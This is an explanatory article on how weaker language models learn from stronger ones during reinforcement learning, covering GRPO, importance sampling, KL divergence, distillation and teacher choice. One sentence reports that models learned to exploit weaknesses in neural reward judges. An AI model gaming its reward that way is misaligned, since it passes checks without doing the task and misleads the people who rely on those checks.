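# Learning from a Stronger Model in the Reinforcement Learning of Language Models: Methods, Conditions and the Capability Gap

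## Reinforcement learning, distillation and the ways to learn from a stronger model

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by training it on its own attempts. The model answers a question several times, an automatic check marks each answer, and the training step makes the better answers more probable. A model that almost never answers correctly gains little from this, because it produces almost no correct answers to reinforce. A stronger model can help by writing whole solutions, writing the opening of a solution for the weaker model to finish, or scoring each word the weaker model wrote. These methods combine reinforcement learning with *distillation*, the older practice of training one neural network to imitate another.

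The *learner* is the weaker model, whose weights change during training. A *teacher* is a stronger model whose weights stay fixed while the learner trains on the teacher's text or scores. A *peer* is a model that trains alongside the learner on the same questions and may be stronger overall or only on some questions.

### Policies, rollouts and verifiable rewards

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program draws the next token from those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the rule that assigns these probabilities is the *policy*, written $\pi_\theta(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far})$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's weights. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A *rollout* is one complete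 sampled response to a prompt.

A *verifiable reward* is a score that a program can compute by rule, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes typical cases. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a rule could compare it with the reference. For programming, a compiler ran the code against test cases. DeepSeek-AI, the developer, avoided using neural networks to judge reasoning because it had seen models learn to exploit weaknesses in such judges. R1-Zero, a version trained with rule-based rewards and no prior training on human-written solutions, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

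The reward arrives once, at the end. It carries no information about which of several thousand tokens earned it.

### One step of GRPO

Much of the work on learning from stronger models builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward, and compares each attempt's reward with that prediction. GRPO drops the second network and compares the rewards of different attempts at the same question.

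A step begins with a question $q$ and a frozen copy of the learner, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Sampling from the copy gives a group of $G$ rollouts $o_1, \dots, o_G$. DeepSeekMath used 64 per question and R1 used 16, while *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026), a study of mathematics and code, used eight. The checker returns a reward $r_i$ for each rollout, and the rollout's *advantage* is its distance from the group's mean, measured in units of the group's standard deviation:

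$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

In a group of eight rollouts with three correct, the mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375. Before scaling, each correct rollout has an advantage of 1 − 0.375 = +0.625 and each wrong one has 0 − 0.375 = −0.375. These advantages sum to zero, since 3 × 0.625 = 5 × 0.375. Dividing them by the standard deviation, 0.484, gives +1.29 and −0.77. The sign of the advantage determines whether the update makes a rollout more or less likely, and its size determines how strongly.

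Dividing by the standard deviation matters most when successes are rare. With one correct rollout in eight, the correct rollout's advantage is +0.875 before the division and +2.65 after. Some later systems omit this step, including those in *CoDistill-GRPO* (Kwon, Sun and colleagues, 2026) and *Verify Before You Distill* (AllSpark Team, 2026). When all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the learner learns nothing from the question. This is usually what happens when a weak learner attempts a hard question.

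With group comparisons, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If a solution is sound for two pages and goes wrong in the last line, the update therefore lowers the probability of every token in it. Bowen Zhang's *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites a case where this seems to have mattered. Z.ai switched its GLM-5.2 model from group comparisons to PPO with a separate advantage for each token, and gave long working sessions as the reason.

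With the advantages fixed, token $t$ of rollout $i$ contributes the term

$$L_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big).$$

The training step changes the weights so as to raise an objective $J$, which averages these terms within each rollout, then across the group, and subtracts a penalty:

$$J(\theta) = \operatorname{mean}_i\big(\operatorname{mean}_t L_{i,t}\big)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

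The ratio inside each term is

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}$$

The *importance ratio* $\rho_{i,t}$ for token $t$ of rollout $i$ is the probability the learner now gives the token, divided by the probability the frozen copy gave it when sampling. *Clipping* keeps the ratio within a range around 1.

Suppose a token in a correct rollout has an advantage of 0.625, and an update has raised its probability from 0.20 at sampling to 0.25, a ratio of 1.25. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the ratio is clipped to 1.2, and the objective takes the smaller of 1.25 × 0.625 = 0.78 and 1.2 × 0.625 = 0.75. The clipped value stays at 0.75 if the probability rises further, so the token no longer contributes to the gradient. If the ratio had instead fallen to 0.7, the objective would take the unclipped value, 0.44, and the gradient would still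 push the token's probability back up. Clipping therefore stops the gradient from pushing a token's probability further in the direction its advantage favors once it has moved far enough, but still allows the gradient to correct movement in the opposite direction.

At the first update after sampling, the learner and the frozen copy are identical, so every ratio is 1. DeepSeekMath made a single update per round of sampling. DeepSeek-R1 split each batch of 8,192 rollouts into 16 parts, so the learner had already changed by the time it trained on the later parts. Values of $\varepsilon$ near 0.2 are common, but DeepSeek-AI set it to 10 in R1's first reinforcement stage. Because a ratio cannot be negative, that setting clips only ratios above 11. DeepSeek-AI reported that a narrow band cut off the gradient for many tokens, while a wide one risked unstable training.

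The last term of the objective, weighted by $\beta$, keeps the learner near a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is often its own starting point. DeepSeekMath set $\beta$ to 0.04 and R1 set it to 0.001. Kwon and colleagues set it to zero, partly because they wanted the small model to move far from its starting point.

### On-policy and off-policy text

Training is *on-policy* when the learner's current weights generated the text it trains on. It is *off-policy* when another policy did, whether a teacher, a peer or an earlier version of the learner. An old rollout therefore becomes off-policy as the learner's weights change. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) notes that scoring the rollout again with the teacher does not make it on-policy.

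The textbook repair for off-policy text is the importance ratio in its general form. If a source policy $\mu$ wrote the text $y$, then for any quantity $f$

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[f(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\,f(y)\right].$$

Importance sampling weights each text by the ratio of its probability under the learner to its probability under the source, so a text three times as probable under the learner counts three times. The weighted average then estimates what the average would be if the learner had written all the texts. GRPO uses the same weighting, but its source is almost identical to the learner. When the two models differ, the ratio for a whole text can become extremely large or shrink toward zero as the text grows longer. Practical systems instead use a ratio for each token, an approximation that has guarantees only while the two policies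 stay close.

Does GRPO need on-policy text at all? The usual theory says yes, up to small differences that the ratio can absorb. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, reach a version of its update by another road. They start from an objective that rewards good answers and penalises movement away from the current policy. The optimum of that objective satisfies a condition linking every pair of answers, and one gradient step on the squared violation of the condition gives

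$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i\mid q),$$

which is GRPO's update without the scaling, the ratio and the clip. At no point does the derivation ask who wrote the answers. On this view clipping, which bounds the movement, does more of the work than the ratio. The result is weaker than it may sound. Yao and colleagues also show, with a toy problem of three possible actions, that unbounded updates on badly distributed data can end in a poor policy. Still, it bears directly on whether a teacher's solution may join a GRPO group without correction.

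### Distillation and its early history

Distillation began as a way to make models smaller. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators and argued that the probabilities a trained classifier gives to wrong answers are informative. A classifier might give a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller one of being a carrot, and these relative probabilities describe how the classifier generalises. Hinton and his colleagues trained the small network on the large network's full set of probabilities, the "soft targets", after flattening them with a *temperature* setting so that the small ones had some influence on training.

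In a test of handwritten digit recognition, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the data used for distillation. After they adjusted one parameter, the small network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, because it had learned about the digit from the probabilities the large network assigned to 3 on images of other digits.

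Text complicates distillation because a translation or a proof is a long sequence of choices. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) compared two ways of handling this in machine translation. Word-level distillation matches the teacher's probabilities at each position of an existing translation. Sequence-level distillation trains the teacher, has it translate the whole training set, and trains the small model on those translations as if they were correct. Sequence-level distillation did better on English to German and about as well on Thai to English. It replaced the teacher's entire distribution with a single output, although that output held only 1.3% of the probability on average in the German experiment. The small model roughly matched the large one and ran ten times faster.

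Sequence-level distillation needs only text from the teacher, and it remains the standard method for imitating closed models. Its weakness is that the learner trains only on prefixes that the teacher wrote. Once deployed, the learner continues from its own text, and a small error can lead to prefixes unlike any in the training data. Song and Zheng cite a result from imitation learning, which predates language models, that an error rate of $\epsilon$ per step on the expert's path can, in the worst case, lead to a total error on the order of $\epsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps. This compounding of errors is the main reason for on-policy distillation, in which the learner writes the text and the teacher supplies token probabilities for it.

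### Forward and reverse KL divergence

To imitate a teacher, the training needs a measure of how far the learner is from it. The usual one is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. Write $p$ for the teacher, $\pi$ for the learner and $c$ for the text so far. In the token-level form that *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) sets out, the two directions are

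$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_a p(a\mid c)\log\frac{p(a\mid c)}{\pi(a\mid c)} \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid c)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid c)}{p(a\mid c)}$$

Forward KL averages over what the teacher would write, and is large when the teacher often uses a token that the learner almost never produces. Reverse KL averages over what the learner would write, and is large when the learner often produces a token to which the teacher gives a low probability. The same definitions apply to whole texts.

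Both reach zero at the same point if the learner can copy the teacher exactly, but their minima differ if it can't. Suppose the teacher splits its probability almost evenly between two good tokens, A and B, and gives a bad token, C, a 1% probability. Suppose also that the learner is too limited to match this, and must either spread its probability evenly across the three tokens or commit to one.

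| | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Learner that spreads | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Learner that commits | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL favours the learner that spreads its probability over several tokens, even though it writes the bad token a third of the time, while reverse KL favours the one that commits to a single good token and has almost lost a good alternative. *MiniLLM* (2023) argued for reverse KL because a small model trained to cover everything the teacher might say ends up producing text the teacher never would. Reverse KL has become the more common choice for language models, though it is known to lose alternatives. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) adds that the two directions agree when the learner is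 large enough and fully optimised, but that these conditions rarely hold in practice.

The two directions also require different information from the teacher. Text sampled from the teacher is enough for the forward divergence, because training on it lowers that divergence on average. Estimating the reverse divergence requires the teacher's probabilities for the tokens that the learner chose.

### What can pass from one model to the other

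A learner can receive three kinds of information from a stronger model: text, scores on the learner's own text, and just which answers or groups succeeded. Each requires a different degree of access to the stronger model.

| What passes | Least access needed | Who wrote the text the learner trains on |
|---|---|---|
| A whole solution | Outputs only | The stronger model |
| The opening of a solution | Outputs only | The stronger model, then the learner |
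| A score for each token | Token probabilities on text the learner wrote | The learner |
| Which answers or groups succeeded | Outputs and an automatic check | Usually the learner |

Text is the easiest output to obtain from a stronger model, but the importance ratio also requires the probability that model assigned to the text, which is the ratio's denominator. Anyone who has only the text of a closed model cannot compute the ratio and must omit it or guess its value.

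The usual score compares the probabilities that the teacher and the learner give the same token. The AllSpark Team's version is $\beta\,[\log p(y_t \mid c) - \log \pi(y_t \mid c)]$, where $y_t$ is the token the learner produced and $\beta$ sets the scale. If the learner gave its token a probability of 0.10 and the teacher gives it 0.30, the score before scaling is +1.10. If the teacher gives it 0.01, the score is −2.30. Each token gets its own score, unlike in GRPO. The score measures agreement with the teacher and has no direct link to whether the answer is right. Computing it requires the teacher's probabilities for text the teacher did not generate, and a way to align the tokens if the two models split text differently.

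Closed models such as GPT and Gemini generally return only text. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) calls training under this restriction black-box distillation. White-box distillation can use the teacher's token probabilities or internals. A closed teacher can still give written feedback on the learner's own attempts. According to *EvoOPD* (2026), it can read them and return a diagnosis or a correction, and *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses teacher responses to build feedback on the learner's current rollouts. The distinction between passing text and passing scores is therefore less sharp than the table suggests.

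Whether the stronger model succeeds on a question is the least informative signal a learner can get from it. The AllSpark Team's system uses only the teacher's pass rate to choose how the learner trains on each question. The teacher attempts the question three times, and a checker marks the attempts. If at least two are correct, the learner trains on the teacher's token scores, and otherwise it trains with ordinary GRPO. The teacher's pass rate can also show that a question is solvable when all of the learner's own rollouts have failed.

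With access to the weights, developers can do all of this, and can also train the student to match the teacher's internal activations or train the teacher too. Kwon and colleagues train a large and a small model together. In early iterations, the large model writes the first tokens of each rollout and the small one finishes it. Throughout training, the large model's token probabilities add to the small model's reward, and both models learn from the resulting text.

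### Three differences that go by the name of "the gap"

Papers often say that a method works, or fails, because of the gap between the two models. The word covers at least three things.

The *score gap* is the difference between two models' average accuracy on a task, so it depends on the task. *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) paired Qwen3-4B-Base with Llama3.2-3B-Instruct. Before training, the Qwen model led by 0.412 to 0.289 on average over seven mathematics benchmarks, but the Llama model led by 0.788 to 0.445 on one of them, the grade-school problems of GSM8K. In another pair, of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the smaller model had the higher success rate on 627 of 7,424 problems, or 8.4%. Some of that will be luck in the sampling, but "stronger" clearly describes performance over a set of questions.

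The *capacity gap* is the difference in size that may stop the learner from reproducing what the stronger model does. A score gap can exist without a capacity gap. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) reports an experiment in which the teacher and the learner were both FLAN-T5 Large. The teacher scored 20.5% on GSM8K and the learner 14.4%, because only the teacher had trained on that kind of problem. After distillation, the learners scored higher than their teacher. Where a capacity gap does exist, it affects what is worth copying. When Hinton and colleagues cut their small network from hundreds of units per layer to 30, the best temperatures dropped to between 2.5 and 4. They took this as a strong sign that a very small network learns better when it ignores part of the large network's output.

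*Policy mismatch* is how improbable one model's text is under another. Zhang and colleagues measured it with an importance ratio averaged per token. For the 1.7-billion-parameter learner, the ratio was 1.00002 on its own rollouts and 0.8955 on those of its larger peer from the same family. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, studied agents that operate a web browser and measured the learner's extra surprise per token on the teacher's text relative to its own. The teacher's corrections were several times as surprising as the learner's own steps. Most of the excess came from the written reasoning, while the corrected actions were close to what the learner might have produced. Training evenly on every token therefore goes mostly toward matching the teacher's prose. The measure cannot separate the style in that prose from reasoning the learner lacks.

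Two models can be equally accurate and still assign very different probabilities to the same response. Suppose both are asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 6. Model A divides 100 by 6 and rounds down in nine rollouts out of ten, and lists the multiples in the tenth. Model B lists them in nine and divides in one. Both models are right 60% of the time with either method, so the score gap is zero. If they share an architecture, the capacity gap is zero too. But a typical rollout from B starts by listing the multiples, which has a probability of 0.1 under A and 0.9 under B, a ratio of one ninth. The KL divergence between their choices of method is 1.76 nats.

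Conversely, a large score gap can come with a small KL divergence. Suppose two models write identical solutions up to one decisive step, which the first gets right with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.3. The score gap is 60 points, but the KL divergence from the second model to the first is only 0.79, all of it at that step.

Distinguishing between a capacity gap, a score gap and a policy mismatch helps explain why training fails. Zhang and colleagues had two differently trained versions of one model, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, share their rollouts without adjusting for the differences between them. The weaker version's average score fell from 0.635 to 0.583, and the stronger version's fell from 0.789 to 0.691. When each version trained alone with a close relative of GRPO, their scores rose to 0.684 and 0.799. Both versions have the same architecture and number of parameters,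 so a capacity gap cannot explain the decline. That leaves the score gap, the policy mismatch, or both as possible causes.

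## Testing whether the learner needs help

Sharing rollouts lowered the scores of both versions of Qwen3-4B, and a stronger model also costs money to run, so it makes sense to check first whether the learner can improve from its own attempts. That depends largely on how often at least one of those attempts is right.

### How often every attempt fails

An *all-fail group* is a group of rollouts for one prompt that all earn a reward of 0. GRPO learns nothing from such a group because the rewards are all equal. If the learner solves a prompt with probability $p$ on each attempt, all $G$ rollouts fail with probability $(1-p)^G$.

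| Success rate per attempt | 8 rollouts all fail | 16 rollouts all fail | 32 rollouts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 3% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 19% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 72% |

At a 1% success rate, the learner needs 69 rollouts for an even chance of one correct answer.

The same formula gives *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right, which is $1-(1-p)^k$. *Pass@1* is ordinary accuracy, and researchers often treat pass@256 as a rough measure of what a model can solve at all. A group in which every attempt fails is weak evidence that the model can't solve the prompt. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a prompt with a pass@256 of 99% still produces eight failures out of eight 87% of the time.

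Small models seem to have this problem more often. Kwon and colleagues plotted the share of zero rewards during training on MATH, a set of competition problems, for Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model had the larger share and learned more slowly. However, the curves show the share of failed rollouts, not the share of groups in which every rollout failed. If half of all rollouts are wrong, every group might be half right, in which case GRPO learns from every prompt, or half the groups might be entirely wrong and the other half entirely right, in which case it learns from none.

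The model may also get worse at hard prompts while they contribute nothing to training, because training on other prompts changes the same weights. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) looked at 18 test questions that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had solved between one and four times in 256 attempts. After reinforcement learning, 11 stayed in that range, four rose above it and three fell to zero. Those three are weak evidence of a decline, since a model that solves a question once in 256 attempts can easily fail every time in another 256.

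### Remedies that need no stronger model

The obvious remedy, sampling more rollouts, raised accuracy by only one to three percentage points in *Learning Beyond What You Sample*. Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained three small base models with GRPO and averaged their accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. Going from 8 to 32 rollouts per problem raised SmolLM3-3B from 32.6% to 35.7%, Qwen3-1.7B from 31.2% to 32.4%, and OctoThinker-3B from 21.2% to 23.4%.

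Another option is to drop all-fail groups and draw new prompts until the batch is full of mixed ones, as DAPO, a variant of GRPO, does. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that DAPO used three to six times as many samples per batch as the other algorithms it compared. DAPO reached 31.4% on the training problems against GRPO's 26.1%, but only 26.5% against 25.1% on held-out problems. The two algorithms differ in other ways too, so resampling may not explain the whole difference. Resampling also leaves the hardest prompts untrained, because it fills the batch with prompts the learner can already solve sometimes.

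Training on easier prompts is a gentler version of the same idea. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sort prompts by how many attempts the learner needs before its first success, averaged over three runs of up to 256 attempts. The levels are Easy (first attempt), Medium (up to 8), Hard (up to 32), Frontier (up to 256) and Beyond (no success). When most prompts are Beyond, they add easier levels to the training set so that enough groups contain a success. Each round of training also included some solutions from a teacher, so they did not test this selection on its own.

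A developer can also change the reward so that an all-fail group still produces an update. Chen and colleagues score a wrong answer −1 without subtracting the group's mean, so a group of eight failures lowers the probability of all eight responses. Their method puts most of its weight on prompts with few or no successes. It raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30, and scores on three other benchmarks stayed within half a point of the untrained model's. GRPO lowered pass@256 on all four. These results come from single training runs, and lowering the probability of wrong answers can only help if the learner has some chance of producing a right one.

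### Does reinforcement learning add solvable problems?

Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether reinforcement learning can build new solutions or only make known ones more reliable. If it can only make known solutions more reliable, the learner needs outside help with prompts it never solves. Otherwise, longer training may be enough.

Yue and colleagues started the dispute. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, in mathematics, code and visual reasoning, and drew up to 1,024 answers per question. The trained models led at small $k$, but the base models caught up and passed them at tens or hundreds of attempts. In a controlled run, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

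| | Held-out pass@1 | Held-out pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

With that many attempts, a model can reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. Of 25 grade-school problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one sound solution. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose its most likely token but got right after reinforcement learning. Even before reinforcement learning, the model solved all 29 when given 64 sampled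 attempts at each.

Chen and colleagues dispute what a falling pass@256 means, arguing that the total can fall even while some problems become newly solvable. If the learner solves a prompt in one of eight attempts, its pass@256 on that prompt is already almost exactly 1. More training on the prompt cannot raise that figure, but it does concentrate the learner's probability on fewer answers, which can make it lose rare solutions to other problems. They found that some problems Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but that a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable.

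Some of those gains will be luck. If a problem goes from no successes to one and the learner hasn't changed, that success was equally likely to fall in either set of 256 attempts. With five successes, the probability that all of them fall in the second set by chance drops below 5%.

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can add something comes from an experiment designed to show it. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings by fixed rules, one step at a time. They then gave it problems whose step-by-step solutions exceeded the 256-token limit, so it could succeed only by using a shortcut that combined several steps. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After GRPO, it could solve problems at those levels within 16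 attempts.

In a repeat of the test, Qwen3-4B had to simplify logic circuits. Before GRPO, it rarely solved the overlong problems even in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, within 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four rising levels of difficulty, and every success used a valid shortcut. The result depended on pretraining. When the small model had seen the simplifying steps mostly in isolation rather than in chains, it never reliably found the shortcuts.

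The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Reinforcement learning can combine steps the learner already performs into a solution. In ordinary training on mathematics, it mostly makes existing solutions more frequent and can eliminate rare ones. None of these experiments clearly shows reinforcement learning supplying a fact or step the learner lacked.

The effect also varies so much between learners that a published average is a poor guide to what will happen to a particular one. Cai and colleagues report that plain reinforcement learning changed pass@256 by −0.5 points on average over five models and three benchmarks, but Qwen3-8B gained about 14 points and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost about 15.

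### When distillation adds something that reinforcement learning does not

Yue and colleagues also tested a distilled model, which DeepSeek had trained on solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k was well above its base model's at every $k$. Kim and colleagues asked whether the gain from those solutions came from the teacher's way of reasoning or its knowledge of mathematics.

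They first confirmed the pattern for reinforcement learning alone by comparing two small base models with versions trained on MATH's 7,500 training problems, using 256 attempts per question. On 500 test problems, accuracy rose from 60.6% to 74.2% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 54.9% to 63.6% for the 3-billion-parameter model. Pass@256 fell from 97.2% to 97.0% for the smaller model and stayed at 95.8% for the larger, though scores that high leave little room for a gain.

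The distillation test compared three models with 1.5 billion parameters. One was the untrained base model. Another was DeepSeek's distilled version, which had trained on about 800,000 of R1's responses. The third was trained for this test on solutions by a stronger model, QwQ-32B, but only to training problems that the base model had already solved at least once in 256 attempts. Those solutions should pass on QwQ's style of reasoning without teaching the learner to solve anything new.

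The third model's accuracy on the test problems rose from 60% to 68%. Its pass@k was higher than the base model's at small $k$ but lower at larger $k$. DeepSeek's version stayed ahead of the base model throughout, and on the 2025 AIME its pass@256 was 70.0% against 56.7%. The base model was still at 56.7% after 512 attempts. Of the 18 test problems that the base model had solved one to four times in 256 attempts, the style-only distilled model never solved seven, and DeepSeek's never solved two.

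Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation adds solvable problems only when the teacher provides new knowledge. Their experiment suggests this but does not isolate the effect of knowledge, because DeepSeek's model also had a different teacher and at least 25 times as much data as the style-only set, which had at most 30,000 solutions. Either could explain the difference in results. The AIME gap is also only four problems out of 30.

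Another of their results complicates the idea that reinforcement learning merely repeats what the base model could already write. Training the base model on its own correct answers raised test accuracy from 62.6% to 63.4%. Training it on correct answers from its reinforcement-trained version raised accuracy to 74.2%, almost equal to that version's 74.8%. The two sets of answers were about equally long, and the second set had fewer phrases such as "let's verify", so neither length nor visible self-checking explains the larger gain.

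### Measuring what a given stronger model could add

A stronger model's average score does not reveal whether it succeeds where the learner fails. A more direct measure is the *rescue rate*, the share of the learner's all-fail prompts that the other model solves:

$$\text{rescue rate} = \frac{\text{prompts where the learner fails every time and the other model succeeds at least once}}{\text{prompts where the learner fails every time}}$$

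Jang and colleagues trained SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-1.7B in separate GRPO runs, with eight rollouts per prompt. SmolLM3 solved 47.9% of the prompts on which all of Qwen's rollouts failed. Qwen solved 18.7% of the prompts on which all of SmolLM3's rollouts failed, so even the smaller model could have supplied some answers that the larger one missed.

Part of any rescue rate comes from simply trying again. If the learner's true success rate on its all-fail prompts is 5%, eight more rollouts per prompt from the learner itself would solve 34% of them, and at a true rate of 1% they would solve 8%. A fair test compares the other model's rescue rate with the learner's own rate over the same number of extra attempts. Without that second figure, it is hard to tell how much of the 18.7% came from an ability that Qwen had and SmolLM3 lacked.

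A high rescue rate does not guarantee a large gain either. When Jang and colleagues used these prompts in GRAFT, their method for exchanging rollouts, SmolLM3 had the lower rescue rate but gained 4.5 points over GRPO, compared with 2.2 for Qwen. The rescue rate measures whether correct solutions are available, but the learner may still be unable to learn from them.

### Measurements to make before training

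A few hundred training prompts are enough for a first look, along with a separate set of test problems. The thresholds below are rough.

- Sample the learner at least 64 times on each training prompt. If most prompts have a success rate above about 10%, the majority of groups of eight will contain a correct answer, and plain GRPO is a reasonable start.
- Work out the share of all-fail groups at the planned group size and at four times that size. A steep drop favours more rollouts or easier prompts. If the share barely moves, the learner's success rate on those prompts is probably far below 1%, and extra sampling will be an expensive way to find answers.
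- On the all-fail prompts, draw one more group from the learner and one of the same size from the stronger model. If the two solve similar numbers, the stronger model offers little beyond extra attempts.
- Check how many of the rescued prompts the learner fails even in 256 attempts. If there are few, the stronger model's solutions will mainly improve reliability, which GRPO may manage alone. If there are many, they could add problems that the learner cannot currently solve.
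- Run GRPO briefly and compare pass@1 and pass@256 on the test problems with their starting values. If both rise, the learner doesn't yet need help. If pass@1 rises while pass@256 falls, stopping earlier may preserve rare solutions. If neither moves and most groups are all-fail, outside solutions are worth trying.

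## Choosing the stronger model

Once the checks show that the learner needs outside solutions, the developer has to choose a model to write them. The strongest model available is a sensible first candidate, but it is often not the best teacher, and the developer can test this with few resources before committing to it. Most of the evidence on this choice comes from sequence-level distillation, which here means *supervised fine-tuning* of a pretrained learner on a fixed set of the teacher's solutions. This training uses no rewards and no rollouts from the learner, so differences between learners are easier to trace to the teacher.

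### When a stronger teacher gives a worse learner

The problem is older than language models. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that stopping the training of an image-classification teacher early could improve the learner it taught. Many papers use "capacity gap" both for this effect and for the difference in size that may cause it.

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, made the best-known case for the effect in written reasoning. They fine-tuned ten models, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on solutions to MATH training problems. In one comparison, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote long solutions that branch and backtrack, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote short ones. In the other, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote the solutions. Li and colleagues kept only problems that both teachers in a pair had solved,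 and averaged each learner's accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. These are the results for the Qwen2.5 learners, in percent:

| Learner's parameters | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
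| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

The evidence about length is much stronger than the evidence about teacher size. On the 5,000-question MATH test, the three smallest learners scored 8, 11 and 5 points lower after learning from long solutions than from short ones. The 0.5-billion-parameter learner's deficit with the 72B teacher comes mostly from AMC, a competition set of only 40 questions, on which it got five fewer right. Its deficit on MATH was 0.9 points. When Li and colleagues repeated the size comparison with Gemma and Llama teachers, the differences for learners of up to 3 billion parameters ranged from −1.8 to +2.7 points.

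### Proposed explanations

Longer reasoning could hurt a small learner because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. A model that makes a mistake on average once in 100 steps completes 20 steps without one 82% of the time, and 100 steps 37% of the time. Long reasoning can correct mistakes, but only if the learner learns to check its work and not just to use the words that accompany checking. After training on long solutions, the 3-billion-parameter learner wrote 3,385 tokens per answer on average, against 576 after training on short ones, and Li and colleagues show a case in which it repeated itself and never stopped. The tokens whose ranking changed most during training were mostly stylistic, such as "wait" and "But".

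A strong teacher may also compress its reasoning too much. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the large teacher writes that 128 is 2⁷ in a single line, while the small one divides by 2 seven times. A learner that cannot follow the single-line version learns less from it. This conflicts with the argument about length, so the number of tokens alone is a poor measure of how hard a solution is to learn from.

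Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models*, write that a strong teacher's targets are often high-entropy, meaning that the teacher spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. This seems more relevant when the learner trains on the teacher's probabilities than when it trains on a fixed solution, which contains only one sampled token at each position.

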